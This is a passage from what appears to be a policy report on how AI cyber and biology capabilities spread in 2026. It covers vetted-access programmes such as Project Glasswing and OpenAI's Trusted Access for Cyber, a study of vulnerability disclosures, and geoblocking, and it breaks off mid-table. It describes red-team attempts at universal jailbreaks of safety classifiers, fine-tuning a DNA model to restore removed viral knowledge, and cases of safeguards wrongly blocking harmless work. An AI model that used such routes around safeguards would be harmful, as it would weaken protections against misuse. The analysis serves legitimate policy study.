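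The model is pessimistic in treating every unfixed flaw as lost on the day the window closes, since real attackers also need time to find flaws and may never find some of them. But it also assumes that publishing a fix does no harm, which is optimistic because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 read the fixes and turned them into working attacks on the browser's current version. Defenders with a head start can therefore put users at risk by publishing fixes, if the patches reach those users slowly.

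### Denial or adaptation

If a lead lasts only months, governments can try to extend it, or accept that it will end and prepare. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued for extending it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper proposes that states treat AI that could serve as a weapon much as they treat the means of making nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States would track advanced chips and stop chip smuggling, protect the weights of the most capable models from theft, and require safeguards in the models that people can use. These measures are aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. The paper argues that rival powers share an interest in this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

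Their argument is strongest for irreversible harms. A small group that released an engineered virus could kill a great many people before any defence was ready, so keeping that capability from even a few such groups would be worth a lot of inconvenience to everyone else.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued for the second course in an essay that same spring, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. Toner argues that matching a capability gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. At first only a few companies can afford to, and a government can watch them. Later, hundreds of builders could do it with fairly ordinary computers, and denying the capability to all of them would require ever more intrusive control over computing. Toner therefore values the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a fairly predictable period in which society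 can strengthen its defences before the capability becomes common. On this view, a policy that counts on permanent denial will fail, and may seriously damage civil liberties first.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, gives two reasons why the cost of training a model of a given ability falls. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less computation to reach the same performance. As a result, more people can afford to train such a model (the access effect), and everyone, including the richest developers, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). A capability can therefore spread widely while the leading developers stay ahead.

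If a hypothetical capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds every year, a developer with $100 million can afford it in about two years and one with $10 million in about four. Downloading published weights is faster because it avoids the training cost entirely, which is why the lags measured in 2026 are much shorter.

Raschka's figures also show capabilities spreading while the leading model stays ahead. By December 2026 anyone could download a model with 337 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368. The value of such a lead depends on the threat. A bank that uses the best model to find security flaws may stay ahead of thieves who use an older one. A lead is less useful against a threat that becomes serious at a fixed level of ability, because a model that is good enough to help someone make a pathogen stays good enough after better models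 appear.

In cybersecurity, the evidence so far favours Toner. Anthropic's restricted release kept Mythos Preview from the public, but GLM-5.3, an openly available model with similar skills, followed within five months. Two months before GLM-5.3 appeared, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already reached this conclusion. In Uren's reading, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believed that anyone could confine such capabilities to well-meaning users. GLM-5.3 also shows a weakness in the case for denial, since a common interest in stopping terrorists is of little help if a rival power lets its companies publish the weights.

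Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that the lag would have been even shorter without limits on chips, and the measurements above can't rule that out. Biology is also a harder case for adaptation than software. A company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but developing a vaccine and vaccinating a population takes far longer than a few months. Where defences take years to build, a lag of three to seven months is too short to rely on, which is a problem for Toner's approach as much as a reason to look for stronger forms of denial.

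Even in software, adapting under time pressure is difficult. In October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described it as the point when AI's cyber risks started to become real. Emergency response teams were overstretched trying to patch the internet, which looked to Lambert like "the system working".

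## Vetted users and versions of one model with different limits

If a dangerous capability will spread within months, the people who fix software need it before attackers get it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to give them that head start by keeping tight limits on their public models and offering versions with looser limits to vetted users.

### One set of weights, several products

The provider of a hosted model can apply different filters to each account. Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses classifiers, separate AI systems that flag distillation attempts and requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The user gets a notice whenever a flagged request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity classifiers. The company also planned a version for biologists, with the biology and chemistry classifiers off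 and the cybersecurity ones still on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same per word.

The difference is small on ordinary work. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% in a test of scientific research tasks, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that triggered the safeguards. The difference is very large on hacking tasks. The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, though nobody in those tests tried to get around them. In a separate exercise, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request, but Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

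According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some misuse shows up only across many requests. To catch it, the company by default keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days for every Fable and Mythos model from version 5 to 5.2. Some business customers had previously used Claude under agreements that Anthropic would store nothing. The company promised not to train models on the retained data and to log every time an employee looked at it, but The Stack reported that the policy had put off some enterprise customers.

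Less than three months later, with version 5.1, Anthropic offered these customers a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, described in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Automated monitoring continues, but the records sit in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers may go without retention, although Anthropic had said it needed the records.

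The line between the public and vetted versions has also moved, so a task that required vetting in June might not have required it in September. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software flaws, a task Fable 5 would have passed to Opus, but it is still not allowed to write exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards became 85% less likely to interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology.

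In August Anthropic added a way to use Mythos without vetting each user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from people who can steer the model directly. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, can therefore have Mythos 5 search their code, but they receive only a list of flaws with suggested patches and cannot ask for an exploit. This applies Shevlane's idea of lending the tool to a single task. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their own products on the same principle.

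### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first vetted group was much smaller. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April with eleven outside partners. They were the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, which make devices, chips or network equipment; the security software companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Claude Mythos Preview, but the announcement did not name them.

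The partners were to use the model defensively, on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in code, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks authorised by a system's owner. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

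Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that all the launch partners are headquartered in the United States and are among the largest makers of software that other firms depend on. Starting with these companies makes sense if the aim is to protect the most users per partner, but it left out the independent researchers who search other companies' software for flaws, often for a reward. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024.

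On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, adding the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) identifies the common factor among the organisations as the damage an attack on their code could do. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access.

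Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

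In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. A programme of about 200 members could serve roughly one in a thousand of them.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI aimed to admit far more people through its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it calls an "identity and trust-based framework". In April 2026 it said it wanted to reach thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, Botcrawl reported. The number actually admitted may differ.

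The programme has several levels. With GPT-5.5, most verified defenders get the general model with fewer refusals on defensive work. A smaller group of approved partners can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI describes as its most permissive cybersecurity model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*. It is meant for authorised work that the general model still refuses, such as confirming in a controlled setting that an attacker could exploit a flaw. SecurityBrief UK reports that individuals who use the most cyber-focused models must turn on extra account security, while organisations can instead declare that their staff log in with a phishing-resistant method.

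Glasswing selected members by how much harm an attack on them could cause. OpenAI's programme mainly tests whether applicants are who they claim to be and do security work. This lets in freelance researchers and small hospitals' IT contractors, whom Glasswing's test would almost never reach, but it also means trusting many more people while knowing less about each. OpenAI was also selective about who got its most permissive level of access, so the two companies differed mostly in how they treated the large group of defenders below that level.

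OpenAI and Anthropic also build their permissive versions differently. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a third-party summary, describes the earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber as a fine-tuned model, which means OpenAI had changed its weights. Anthropic can change a customer's limits by changing the classifiers around a shared model. A separate permissive model gives the developer another valuable file to guard, because a thief would not need to remove the refusals.

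### How vetting works in practice

In October 2026 Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then covered only its less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides applicants into three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attack tests on power grids, flight systems or transfers between banks |
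| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2. An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators applies on behalf of everyone. Both describe the security work they intend to do.

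The higher tiers also require evidence of purpose. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public register of software flaws. An in-house attack-testing team must name its leader, prove that its company has a security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. For Specialized Access, applicants must explain what they cannot do at the tier below, and Anthropic reviews each case with the US government.

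Approval covers only some uses. Members may use the model on their own organisation's code and systems. They need separate permission to use it for clients, and clients may never prompt it themselves. No tier permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic (2026) told a member by email that ransomware development stays blocked whatever the member's status. Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology safeguards in place.

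Anthropic relies on monitoring after it approves members. Members must accept data retention unless they have an exemption, and by default people review requests that automated systems flag. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Vetted access in biology

A person asking a chatbot for help usually gives some hint of the purpose. Biological sequence models are trained on DNA or proteins instead of prose, and a user typically submits only a sequence and gets back another sequence or a score. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which mutations would help the virus escape immunity. Such a prediction helps a vaccine designer prepare for new variants, but it could also help someone who wanted the vaccine to fail. If both submit the same sequence, the model has no basis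 for answering one and refusing the other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that the methods used to align general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological ones.

Developers have tried removing dangerous knowledge instead. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of the COVID-19 virus.

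This makes the user's identity more important than the request. Chan and colleagues argue that the danger depends not only on the model but also on users' expertise, intent and access to laboratory equipment and materials. A serious vetting scheme would therefore have to check a researcher's institution, project and facilities. It would also have to keep the weights on the provider's servers, since anyone with a copy could repeat the Evo 2 experiment. It is too late to restrict the weights of many tools this way. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. It examined 57 leading ones in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Companies that make DNA to order can still screen a design before making it, but they often look for similarity to known threats, and AI can produce sequences that function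 like a known threat without resembling it.

General-purpose models are now good enough at biology to raise the same problem. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models. Anthropic considered this ability useful for medicine, but also potentially useful for designing dangerous viruses, so it had Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry questions put to Fable 5. In August, professional researchers in those fields still had to use Opus models. Anthropic set up a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and enrolled the first few participants, initially in the United States. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through the program.

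The people most likely to pass vetting in biology already have laboratory skills. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making viruses. In a 2026 study of tasks done on a computer, however, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. If a lack of practical skill holds novices back, a malicious biologist who passes vetting could be more dangerous than a member of the public with the same model.

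### Vetting errors

Even a good check will turn away many honest people when few applicants are malicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them mean harm. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly refuses one honest applicant in twenty would admit one attacker and turn away about 500 honest applicants. A stricter check might catch the last attacker but would probably refuse more honest applicants.

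A security researcher described such a refusal in the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The researcher already belonged to Anthropic's programme and passed the identity check for OpenAI's, but could not get in. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme did not allow retries or appeals. The researcher suspected a software fault, because a colleague on the same team had got in after several tries on different devices. This is one person's account, but the reply gave the applicant no way to find out whether a judgement or a bug had caused the refusal.

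Safeguards also stop harmless work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) was blocked after asking Claude about new settings in Git, a program developers use to track code changes. Anthropic warns approved members that the safeguards may still block work their tier permits. Members can send wrongly blocked requests to a review team through a form.

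Wrongly admitted users are harder to spot, because an identity check confirms a name but reveals little about intent. Several security controls, including background checks for the higher tiers, also rest on the organisation's own word. At the lowest tier, a company on Anthropic's Team plan gets access for every user on its account, so people Anthropic never examined can use the less restricted version. Red Team Access is stricter. Only members of the team named in the application may join, and if the company exceeds its user limit, everyone there loses access until it complies.

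Vetting can fail when users share credentials, because an API key, the string of characters that lets a program use the model, works for whoever holds it. Anthropic makes keys for Defense Access expire within seven days and will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026. The higher tiers already require members to turn API keys off. These rules make access harder to lend or steal, but they do little to stop an approved employee from misusing it. Anthropic also has fewer records for detecting misuse by customers who are exempt from data retention.

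### Published criteria and appeals

In a June 2026 RUSI commentary, Hurel criticised companies for setting access tiers without shared standards and asked what recourse excluded people had. Hurel noted that some security researchers did not know what kind of access they had received or how freely they could use it to test a model. Hurel considers "trusted partner" a political label used in place of a technical description. The commentary recommends that companies and governments first agree on a common vocabulary and publish basic criteria, and leave formal standards for later. It also recommends borrowing rules from information security, such as giving users no more access than a task needs and setting an end date for that access.

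The criticism applied to Glasswing. Anthropic had published its general aim, but not the full list of members or a threshold that applicants could try to meet. Its public statements on safeguards were also hard to check. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called robust enough for a general release. Final tests may have finished in between, but without a published standard outsiders could not tell what had changed.

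Anthropic has since answered part of the criticism. Its programme page now sets out what each tier permits and which evidence counts. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed possible reasons for refusal, but the current page omits them. Some were factual, such as being unable to confirm what an organisation does. Others would be hard for an applicant to disprove, such as the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access, which may depend on the laws of its country. In the October version, Anthropic also promised more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI presents objective identity checks as a way to avoid arbitrary gatekeeping, though objective rules do little to help an applicant who cannot find out which one they failed.

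Neither company lets people appeal its decisions to an outside party. People who fail Anthropic's identity check can try again and then ask for help, and those with banned accounts can appeal to the company. Organisations refused a tier can reapply after seven days. Existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic picked in the spring, moved into Specialized Access without needing fresh approval for current models, while newcomers had to make a case to both the company and the US government.

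In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants, who for now can ask only the company that rejected them to reconsider.

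## What early access for selected firms did to software security

Organisations lobbied to join Project Glasswing because they expected Claude Mythos Preview to make their software safer. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tested this in November 2026 by comparing firms that had the model with firms that Anthropic's rules excluded.

### The firms and the records

Publicly disclosed software flaws usually get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and an entry in an international register. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 flaws listed only in China's national database, and matched each flaw to the company whose product it affects.

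Thirteen firms count as having access: Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies excluded all of them throughout. Russian firms were also barred, but they publish so few CVEs that including nine of them added only ten flaws. A second comparison group has 26 large non-Chinese companies, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, that Anthropic did not name as members at launch. Some may have joined when the programme expanded on 2 June, so Mosk uses this group only through the end of May.

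The study uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed rather than their levels. Suppose firms with access went from 100 flaws a month to 300, while excluded firms went from 10 to 15. The count tripled in the first group and grew by half in the second, so the estimated effect of access would be a doubling (3 divided by 1.5). The groups can differ in size, but the estimate depends on the assumption that both would have grown at the same rate if nobody had received the model.

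The comparison is useful only if Mythos Preview was much better than the models other firms could use. On ExploitBench, which measures how many attack goals a model achieves when writing exploits for known kinds of software, Mythos Preview scored 57.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, scored 38.1, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. The lead over OpenAI is open to dispute, since Epoch AI noted in its review that, according to some sceptics, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of other cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench also tests writing exploits, while the study counts flaws found. But Chinese firms could not use GPT-5.5 either, so the gap between their models and those available to Glasswing members was wide on any of these measures.

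### More flaws disclosed

Before the launch, firms with access each disclosed about 29 flaws a month on average. Mosk estimates that this number rose by about 36 relative to the Chinese firms, more than doubling. The rise started in March 2026, when partners were already trying the model ahead of the announcement.

Epoch AI found a similar surge in a simpler count with no comparison group. Notable organisations published around 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In July they published around 2,500.

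Mosk's data suggest that the surge did not consist of trivial flaws or of old ones that companies had been holding back. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those rated above the median for potential damage, rose by about 150%. Flaws that an attacker can use over the internet without a password roughly doubled. Memory errors, which AI finds most easily because a crash confirms them, also roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. As for old flaws, the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

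Published finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32. Mosk considers this the most direct evidence that the model was producing new discoveries, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise. The rest came from outsiders or unnamed finders. Some outsiders worked for other Glasswing members (Google has a team that searches other companies' products), but many had no access to Mythos.

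Finding more flaws could also have slowed repairs. Mosk checked this with data from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws from researchers, passes them to vendors, and records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor fixed it. Firms with access did not get slower at fixing flaws relative to other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass other people's fixes on to users.

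### Which doubts the checks answer

Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, and the large US firms it picked might have pulled ahead of Chinese router makers anyway. Mosk reran the analysis in several ways to see how much the result depends on the comparison:

| Version of the comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All Chinese firms, October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
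| Same, but with a method that gives more weight to large firms | About 210% |
| Only the 27 best-known Chinese firms | About 90% |
| Allowing firms with access their own long-term growth trend | About 100% |
| Separating out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 | About 63% |
| The 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | About 40% |
| A pretend launch one year earlier | None |

The pretend launch and the growth trend address the concern that these firms were already moving ahead of others before April. The rise is still at least about 100% when any single firm is left out, including Google or Microsoft, so no one firm accounts for the result. Only thirteen firms had access, but statistical tests designed for small groups also support the result.

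These checks cannot rule out an effect from Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, because Chinese firms were barred from all of Anthropic's models. When Mosk separates out the effect of Opus 4.6, the rise attributed to Mythos Preview falls by almost half. This adjustment probably overcorrects, because it assigns March to Opus although partners were already using Mythos then. The estimate also barely changes under the method that gives more weight to large firms. Still, part of the gap between the two groups may come from Anthropic's general ban on Chinese customers rather than from Glasswing.

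The 26 non-Chinese companies could buy the same public models as Glasswing members, so comparing members with them comes closer to isolating the effect of Mythos. This comparison shows a rise of 40%, against 120% in the comparison with Chinese firms, and the 40% is less certain statistically. Much of the difference comes from timing. The 40% covers only April and May, and the comparison with Chinese firms also showed smaller rises in the first two months of access, roughly 27% and 68% above the February level. The largest rises came from June on, when Anthropic had already released newer models, so the full-period figure of 120% does not isolate the effect of Mythos Preview.

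The 40% would understate the model's effect if some of the 26 companies in the comparison group had the model too. Some may have been among the unnamed organisations that also got it at the launch. In a May update on Glasswing, Anthropic mentioned that Oracle, one of the 26, was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

China's disclosure rules could also have distorted the comparison. Companies there must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not share details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. If China had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, and the effect of early access would have looked larger than it was. But Chinese disclosures rose from about 157 a month in the six months before the launch to about 193 a month in the six months after it. The share published through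 independent bodies, which don't need the vendor's consent, stayed near 60%. Mosk acknowledges that public data can't reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

The study also covers only disclosed flaws, and disclosure normally waits until a fix exists. Anthropic said that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all thirteen firms. Repairs may therefore have been the bottleneck after all for flaws not yet in the data. The study also doesn't measure whether users installed the fixes, which matters because slow installation wiped out much of the value of a head start in the earlier calculation.

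### Where the outside researchers went

Independent researchers excluded from Glasswing now had to compete with vendors' teams that had access to Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024 and were not affiliated with a Glasswing firm.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than a comparison with unexposed researchers would predict. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies, and they were no less likely to be active in a given month. The change was small for most individuals. Among the 981 researchers who had done over half their work on Glasswing code, it came to about one fewer flaw in that code per researcher every two years.

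Mosk concludes that AI led these researchers to move to other companies' software rather than quit, so firms without the model got some benefit from it. That is plausible, but the evidence about the researchers is weaker than the evidence about the firms. The researchers' reports on Glasswing code were already declining gradually during 2025. Outsiders as a whole also reported about three times as many flaws in Glasswing products as before, mostly because of newcomers with no credits in 2024, so vendors had evidently left some flaws for outsiders to find. The newcomers may have been using public AI models, which were improving over the same months, and competition from them could have pushed out the specialists as much as Mythos did.

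### What attackers did with the extra flaws

Because many users are slow to install fixes, doubling the number of published flaws could have led to more attacks. Mosk looked for such attacks in two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used, one kept by the US government's cybersecurity agency and one by the security firm VulnCheck.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. In the comparison with large non-Chinese firms, attackers exploited about 6.5 flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. The share can fall while the number stays the same if firms publish more flaws. For example, if the thirteen firms publish 340 flaws a month and attackers exploit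 6.5 of them, the share is 1.9%. If the firms publish two-thirds more and attackers exploit the same number, the share is about 1.1%.

The result still has some value because the extra flaws did not lead to a visible rise in attacks, even though they weren't obviously harmless. A standard scoring system rated them as likely to be exploited as earlier flaws, and the number with published exploit code rose about as fast as disclosures did, at least relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

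A stronger claim would be that Mythos found flaws before attackers could. If so, the number of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers already use when they become public, should fall. It has not fallen so far, but six months is too short to tell, because Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month and attackers had probably prepared most of those seen by September before the launch. Mosk calls the decline in the exploited share suggestive and says the counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. The Chinese comparison rests on especially little data, with only eight flaws exploited within three months, against 59 at the Glasswing firms.

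### Anthropic's ledger of open-source flaws

Figures from another part of Anthropic's work look much worse. Besides giving partners access to Mythos, Anthropic runs its models on open-source software, reports the flaws they find to each project's maintainers, and tracks these reports in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed on 2 November, out of 37,966 reported findings, and said this "looks like a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists another 4,866 that were reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed.

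Most of the 37,966 are candidates that no human has checked, so they are a poor basis for judging how many flaws get fixed. The count of 217 is also too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, notes that 217 flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 as patched. The larger number includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. Anthropic (2026) says it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects by then, so maintainers had patched about one in eight.

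That is still a small share, though many of the reports were probably recent, since the public ledger had grown by more than 4,600 entries in eight weeks. Large companies are also slow to fix flaws. Before the launch, Glasswing firms fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days, according to Mosk's figures.

VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is harder to answer. Anthropic states that 94.2% of findings are real flaws, but that figure covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identified human capacity to check findings as the company's bottleneck. Poireault notes that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in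 bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he went through, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

VulnCheck had warned that the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely somebody else is to find it. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) later took the same view, reporting that the same flaws are rediscovered more often as models improve. From January 2027, the company will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for others. The shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind, though Anthropic will send a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and will agree to longer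 schedules for software that is hard to update.

VulnCheck's and Mosk's findings are compatible because the two measured different software at different stages. Mosk counted flaws in the products of thirteen organisations, nearly all of them companies with paid security teams, and counted a flaw only once it was public, so a backlog of unfixed reports would not appear in the data. The ledger lists flaws in open-source software that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, whether or not anyone has fixed them. As KIberblick explains, it leaves out flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and patches in its own products. The record of the Linux Foundation, the only open-source organisation among Mosk's thirteen, is consistent with this explanation. It averaged 8.9 disclosed flaws a month before the launch and 9.5 from June to September, while Microsoft went from about 100 to 592.

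Staffing seems to matter more than whether the code is open. Mozilla's Firefox browser is open source, but Mozilla has paid engineers and a system for testing, sorting and patching what a model reports. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* cites Mozilla's figures that Mythos identified 271 bugs for one version of Firefox, 180 of them rated high severity, and that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April. The paper breaks the cost of an accepted fix into finding a candidate, checking it, preparing a patch, and the maintainer's time for review and release. Even if a model finds a hundred candidates cheaply, a volunteer project still needs people to do the later steps in their free time.

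VulnCheck and Mosk disagree about how to interpret attackers' limited use of these flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and it treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Mosk sees fixing flaws before attackers find them as the purpose of the exercise. The number would be low whether the danger was exaggerated or the fixes came in time. It is also not unusually low, since attackers use only about 1% of all published flaws within two or three months.

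### The firms left out

Chinese firms found somewhat more flaws after April, but the firms with access moved far ahead of them. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control set by a private company rather than a government. On this evidence, the restriction produced a difference in software security along national lines, at least in how many flaws companies found and disclosed. The study does not show that Chinese products suffered more attacks as a result.

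Such an effect would be hard to see yet. When attackers use a flaw in a Chinese product, the first evidence appears a median of 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the day of publication for flaws in Glasswing firms' products. Data that end in October 2026 would therefore miss much of any increase.

A large non-Chinese company that Anthropic passed over in April could be admitted in June, but a Chinese company could never qualify, whatever its security record or plans. This also affects people outside China who buy phones, laptops and routers from Chinese firms. Most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which attackers gather into large networks of infected devices. If the makers are slower to find the flaws, attackers can use those devices for longer.

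The gap may have begun to narrow in August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to search their own code. Mosk's comparison of the firms ends in September, too early to show whether Chinese companies caught up.

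## Blocking users by country and by company ownership

The ban that kept Chinese firms out of Project Glasswing is a form of geoblocking, or refusing service by location. A provider has to work out where a customer is and who is behind the account, which is difficult over the internet.

### Lists and checks

Providers usually start from a list of places they serve. OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports its API but publishes no list of those it excludes. Every place not listed is unsupported, including mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The list includes Afghanistan, which the Taliban govern, so a government's hostility to the United States is evidently not OpenAI's only criterion.

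The provider then has to enforce the list. Qian (2026), in *How to buy cheap Claude tokens*, describes Anthropic's checks as the most rigorous in the industry. New users need a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also asked some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Each check establishes something fairly narrow:

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
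|---|---|---|
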